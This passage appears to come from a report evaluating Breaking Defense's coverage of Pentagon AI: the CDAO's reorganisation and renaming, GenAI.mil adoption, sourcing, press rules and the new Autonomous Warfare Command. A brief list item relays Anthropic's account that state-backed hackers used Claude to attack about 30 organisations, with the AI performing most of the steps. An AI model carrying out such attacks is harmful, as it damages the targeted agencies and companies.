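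In late 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would merge the JAIC with several other technology offices and programs to form the CDAO, which was fully operating in 2022. The merger included Project Maven, which had started by using AI to find possible targets in surveillance video. The new office reported directly to the deputy secretary and had authority over policy, research and procurement, which the Pentagon normally splits among three under secretaries. Shanahan, formerly of the JAIC, had asked for buying authority in 2020.

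The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 14, 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. DefenseScoop had the news first, and Freedberg credited it in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025). He asked former officials what the move meant. Shanahan said it signaled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the 2023 revision of the autonomous weapons policy, called it "pretty risky". A third former official, who did not want to be named, could see an advantage if the move brought AI into the Pentagon's normal business, but worried that a research office was the wrong place for technology that the military needed to deploy quickly. The Pentagon replied that the change would add no bureaucracy and would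 create "a powerful innovation engine".

So far, the Pentagon has not neglected AI in the way critics feared. A strategy issued in January 2026 put the CDAO in charge of "eliminating blockers", meaning rules and other obstacles to using AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. The office's deputy head, Andrew Mapes, told Federal News Network in *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the new arrangement let it "move much more quickly". Mapes was unlikely to criticize his own superiors, but the Pentagon also expanded its use of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform built by the software company Palantir. These changes do not resolve Shanahan's complaint about access, because the office was still under Michael.

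On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. In September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents, websites and job titles. Breaking Defense reported on a "redesignation" that followed from Trump's push. This was almost certainly the CDAO's renaming, since the Pentagon used the same word in its announcement. Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said that it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) summarizes the announcement, which promised that existing programs and contracts would continue as before.

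The new name does not mean the Pentagon has a new kind of AI. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that would exceed human abilities. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts called the term more aspirational than accurate.

The office also became less open about who ran its programs. Before the change, its website named the people in charge of the main ones, but Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the site now listed only Stanley and Mapes. An anonymous source told her that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer ran the Maven Smart System and that several other senior jobs were empty. The Pentagon would not say who now ran Maven.

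### Language models, from "showstopper" to GenAI.mil

Freedberg went back to Shanahan and Groen in April 2023, when both had retired and ChatGPT was a few months old. The subheading of Breaking Defense's *Pentagon should experiment with AIs like ChatGPT* (2023) attributes the word "showstopper" to both generals, but only Shanahan uses it in the article. He called hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, "a showstopper for intelligence". Groen agreed that practical use was "still years away".

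Breaking Defense tested the problem by asking chatbots about the two men. ChatGPT correctly identified Shanahan as the JAIC's former director but wrongly described him as a fighter pilot and an adviser to the AI company DeepMind. A newer version gave him two children who do not exist. Researchers told Freedberg that these errors happen because a language model builds its answer one word at a time, choosing among the most likely next words, and has no separate store of facts to check. Many Air Force generals are former fighter pilots, so the fighter pilot error was plausible.

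Neither general wanted the Pentagon to wait for a fix. Shanahan was more worried that the government was doing so little with the technology, and he wanted to give users access to it, with limits and training. Groen preferred to start with narrower AI for jobs like managing supplies, then add language models on top when they were ready.

In June 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that "no human hands" took part in producing or distributing some of its reports. He said the agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps, had a special template to mark them. Freedberg included the story in his year-end review, but got the agency's name slightly wrong, calling it "Geospatial-Imagery".

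Freedberg's account does not establish that the showstopper had gone, because he did not specify what kind of software wrote the reports or how often they were wrong. The agency had taken over part of Project Maven, which he described as a very different kind of AI from ChatGPT. A program that fills in a fixed form from image data leaves far less room for invented details than a chatbot that answers any question.

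The rest of the Pentagon got access to language models in December 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Michael announced GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models to all three million military and civilian staff. The CDAO lists contractors as eligible too. The site is cleared only for sensitive but unclassified information, so it can't be the tool Freedberg imagined in 2023, a ChatGPT trained on secret intelligence. The military's use of Claude on classified networks came closer to that.

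Use has grown very quickly. In 2025 Michael said that fewer than 50,000 of the Pentagon's three million people, or under 2 percent, used any AI in their work. By July 2, 2026, GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). That would be more than half the workforce if they were all Pentagon employees. That total may include people who tried the site once, so it is better evidence of how many have access than of how much of their work now depends on AI.

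## What line does it take, and how far do readers rely on it?

Breaking Defense takes no position on autonomous weapons in its description of itself, so the best guide to the site's outlook is what its reporters write under their own names. Freedberg's review of 2025 is the clearest example. He wrote in Breaking Defense that in the three years since ChatGPT's launch AI had gone "from novelty toy to workaday tool", even for soldiers and military planners. He picked five of the site's stories from the year as "especially significant — or ominous":

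- Ukraine trained targeting software on battlefield data and put small AI models on its attack drones. The models steered the drones over the last few hundred meters to targets that people had chosen.
- The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency circulated reports that no human had written.
- The Joint Fires Network became a regular acquisition program.
- AI planned quickly in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment but got some of the plans wrong.
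- Hackers backed by Beijing used Anthropic's Claude to attack about 30 government agencies and companies.

Freedberg's main doubt about military AI is whether it works. He called automatic matching of weapons to targets a "potentially war-winning advantage" if commanders can trust the plans. He called the Air Force's faulty plans the "disturbing underbelly" of the same technology and asked whether the military could find such errors "before the shooting starts". He counted getting "more warheads on more targets" as a benefit. Many campaigners against autonomous weapons would object to a machine choosing whom to kill even if it never made a mistake, but the review does not raise that objection. It also leaves out Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks on a treaty.

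Freedberg also took the American side in the review. He contrasted "democratic nations like the US and Ukraine" with authoritarian states, which he said tolerated more collateral damage. His account of the Chinese hacking came from Anthropic, whose product the hackers had used. He wrote "as alleged by Anthropic" once, but elsewhere in the passage he presented the company's account as fact, including its estimate that the AI carried out at least 80 percent of the steps.

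His earlier work is similar. In 2017 he wrote about soldiers and drivers who trusted machines too much, and in 2019 he defended the Army's ATLAS gun turret against headlines about killer robots. He generally accepts that the military will use AI and asks whether a particular system is ready.

Breaking Defense also publishes commentary by outsiders, as its founding editor did at DoD Buzz, and some of these guests work in the arms industry. A guest's argument for buying more drones reflects the guest's own views. Neither guest commentary nor Freedberg's analysis commits the publication to a position on banning autonomous weapons.

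### Who gets quoted

Critics of the trade press often say its reporters depend on the officials and contractors they cover. The table lists the main sources in eight of Breaking Defense's AI stories from 2019 to 2026.

| Story | Serving or former officials | Companies | Researchers | Critics and arms-control groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS gun turret, 2019 | Two Army engineers | – | Paul Scharre | Stuart Russell |
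| Revised Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Pentagon did not reply | – | Scharre, Zachary Kallenborn | Michael Klare |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2023 | State and Defense departments | – | One outside expert | Klare; Stop Killer Robots, from its public statements |
| ChatGPT and the military, 2023 | Two retired generals | – | AI researchers | – |
| AI office moved under research chief, 2025 | Three former officials, Pentagon statement | – | – | – |
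| DASH-2 planning experiment, 2025 | One Air Force general | – | – | – |
| DASH-3 planning experiment, 2026 | One Air Force colonel | – | – | – |
| Anthropic labeled a supply chain risk, 2026 | Pentagon spokesman | Anthropic's chief executive | – | – |

Serving or former officials are main sources in seven of the eight stories, researchers in four and critics in three. Only one story relies on a company, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. These stories therefore support the charge that Breaking Defense depends on officials, but not that it depends on contractors.

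All three stories that include critics are about rules for weapons. In the two about the Air Force's planning experiments, the main source on the software's performance was an officer from the service that ran the test. Outside criticism would be most useful there, because readers have no other way to check the results. Good questions can partly make up for its absence. The colonel in charge of DASH-3, for example, gave Breaking Defense a long list of reasons not to take his service's favorable numbers at face value.

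The summaries in the year-end review name much the same mix: three American officers, Anthropic, and one researcher, Kateryna Bondar. Bondar, a former Ukrainian defense official, had shared her study of Ukraine's drones with the site.

Eight stories are a small sample, and Freedberg wrote six of them. They lean toward policy and experiments. Stories about contracts and new weapons probably quote more executives. For example, the site's Middle East bureau chief interviewed the head of General Atomics' aircraft business. The table also doesn't measure how much space each source got. In the story about the UN talks, most of it went to the US government.

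### The Pentagon's press rules

In October 2025, the Pentagon told reporters to accept new rules or give up their building passes. Under the rules, the Pentagon could treat a reporter as a security risk for seeking information that officials had not cleared for release, even if it was unclassified. The Pentagon said that it was protecting sensitive information and that access to the building was a privilege. Breaking Defense refused to sign and issued a joint statement with other defense trade publications. Mehta also criticized the rules. Most large American news organizations refused too, and in December The New York Times sued, arguing that the rules violated the Constitution.

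The refusal is good evidence of independence, because a trade publication has more to lose than a general newspaper if officials stop talking to it. But Breaking Defense lost less than it might seem, because most of its competitors also left the Pentagon and few of them gained an advantage.

Breaking Defense still had sources after leaving. In 2026 it obtained Pentagon memos on removing Anthropic's software and on a new manager for drone programs, and the Air Force let it interview the colonel who ran DASH-3. But leakers choose which memos to share, and a reporter without a pass has fewer chances to ask an official in the corridor what a memo means.

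Relations were still bad a year later. The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026) reports that Hegseth attacked the press in the speech announcing the command.

### Audience, citations and awards

The audience figures come from the company's own brochure for advertisers. They measure how many people visit the site but not how far they trust it.

The claim that Breaking Defense is the world's largest news organization devoted to defense also comes from the company, and Breaking Defense gives no figures to support it. Its staff page lists 28 editorial people, including six contributors, several of whom also write for other publications. Whether that makes it the largest depends partly on what counts as one organization. Defense News has the same publisher as Military Times, Army Times, Navy Times, Air Force Times and Marine Corps Times, and they share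 stories. Breaking Defense may well be larger than Defense News alone, but it is less likely to be larger than the whole group.

Citations are better evidence of reliance. For example, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, writes in the introduction to a report on military AI that military leaders credit Project Maven with greatly shortening the time it takes to find and strike targets. The source is a May 2025 Breaking Defense article by Theresa Hitchens, in which the head of the agency running part of Maven made that claim. In the next paragraph, the institute warns that many claims about how well military AI works "remain untested".

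The Brennan Center therefore relied on Breaking Defense to report accurately what an official had said, without accepting that the official was right. For failures and harm to civilians, the same introduction cites national newspapers: The Wall Street Journal on American drones that performed badly in Ukraine, and The Washington Post and The New York Times on Israel's use of AI in Gaza. One introduction doesn't establish a general pattern, but the sources in the table are consistent with this split. Researchers have also cited the site to correct it, as Gregory Allen did in 2022 over the supposed rule that a human must approve every shot.

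Think tanks treat its journalists as colleagues. CNAS's *The Pentagon Is Using Artificial Intelligence Right Now. Here’s How* (2025) promoted the first of the site's AI roundtables, on October 22, 2025, and called Freedberg its "in-house AI expert". Joshua Wallin of CNAS and Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, joined him and Mehta. This circle of journalists and researchers is fairly small. Bondar's study was the first of the five stories in the year-end review two months later, and Scharre, another CNAS researcher, is a main voice in two of the eight stories in the table. These people know the subject well, but a reader who sees the same few names in articles and roundtables could mistake their agreement for a wider consensus.

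Staff biographies mention journalism awards but do not credit any to the site's reporting on AI. The awards include News Emmys, a share in a Pulitzer Prize and several prizes for defense journalism. Diana Stancy won hers for work at Navy Times, and Valerie Insinna won hers at Defense News.

Breaking Defense and other newsrooms hire from each other. Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, reported that Insinna returned after a year covering commercial aviation for Reuters and that Paul McLeary left for Politico after more than three years. Mark Pomerleau came from DefenseScoop, and the production editor spent over a decade at Defense One. These moves suggest other editors respect the staff. They also mean the rival publications draw on many of the same people, and probably many of the same contacts.

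### Four publications and one new command

Coverage of the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026, offers a useful comparison between Breaking Defense and those rivals. The planned combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from more than one service, would put a four-star officer in charge of buying and using drones and other robotic systems.

The idea was already public, as DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026) had reported on April 29 that Hegseth told Congress to expect a smaller autonomous warfare command under an existing command. In June a Senate committee went further and proposed a full combatant command in its annual defense bill. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) reported that it would have special powers to test equipment and limited powers to buy it. Defense One (2026) quoted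 committee staff, one of whom said that Ukraine's separate drone service had partly inspired the senators. It also reported that nobody had explained how the command would fit with the Pentagon's existing drone groups.

Breaking Defense made its main contribution around the start of July, when it obtained a memo in which Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems, known as DRPM-UxS (Breaking Defense, 2026). The manager would report directly to Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg and take over all the services' ground robots, all their small drones and almost all their unmanned boats. DefenseScoop published its own story on the new "drone boss" on July 1.

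That office turned out to be the start of the new command. According to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a summary on Newsroom America of the Pentagon's announcement, Hegseth told DRPM-UxS to lead Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command. He put Owen West, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, in charge. A reader of Breaking Defense in July would have known which programs the office controlled, but not that a command would come out of it.

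The order of publication on September 30 matters little, because Hegseth made the announcement in a speech. Newsroom America published its summary at 4:36 p.m. Washington time. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) followed at 5:01 and ran in Military Times and other sister titles of Defense News. DefenseScoop published its story at 5:46. Defense One published *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* at 7:01, in which Peniston (2026) counted the new command as the military's 12th combatant command.

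The omissions in a first-day story are more revealing. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), DefenseScoop's report, gave the target date of October 1, 2027, and explained that the Pentagon needed legislation. But it quotes only Hegseth and does not mention the Senate's proposal or the people who had already objected to it. One was the Air & Space Forces Association, which supports the Air Force and Space Force and had warned that a robotics command "would greatly complicate" how all the services develop, buy and use unmanned systems (AFA, 2026). Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had told Responsible Statecraft that another four-star post contradicted Hegseth's plan to cut four-star generals by 20 percent.

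Vincent also reported that Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey would help direct Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that Hegseth announced in the same speech. She identified Luckey with Anduril but did not ask whether a company that sells autonomous weapons should help decide which technologies the military needs. A week later, Turse (2026) argued in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*, an article on the general news site The Intercept, that the plans invited conflicts of interest.

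Defense One covered the practical problems more in the following weeks. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service would set up its own component of the command. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) then found that the start-up money depended on a budget bill that might not pass.

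DefenseScoop had the most important later document, a one-page memo dated November 30. Vincent reported that the Pentagon planned to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December. According to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the legislation. The Pentagon may therefore try to build much of the command without waiting for a vote. Vincent also joked about the project's name, pointing out that France went on to win the war after the English victory at Agincourt in 1415, which Hegseth had praised.

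Breaking Defense's coverage of this event was strong on who would control the programs, DefenseScoop's on the Pentagon's timetable and Defense One's on the money. Neither of Vincent's two stories mentions Directive 3000.09, although a command built to field autonomous systems quickly is likely to test the directive's review process. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* led with the limits that the same Senate bill would put on military AI and covered the robotics command only later.
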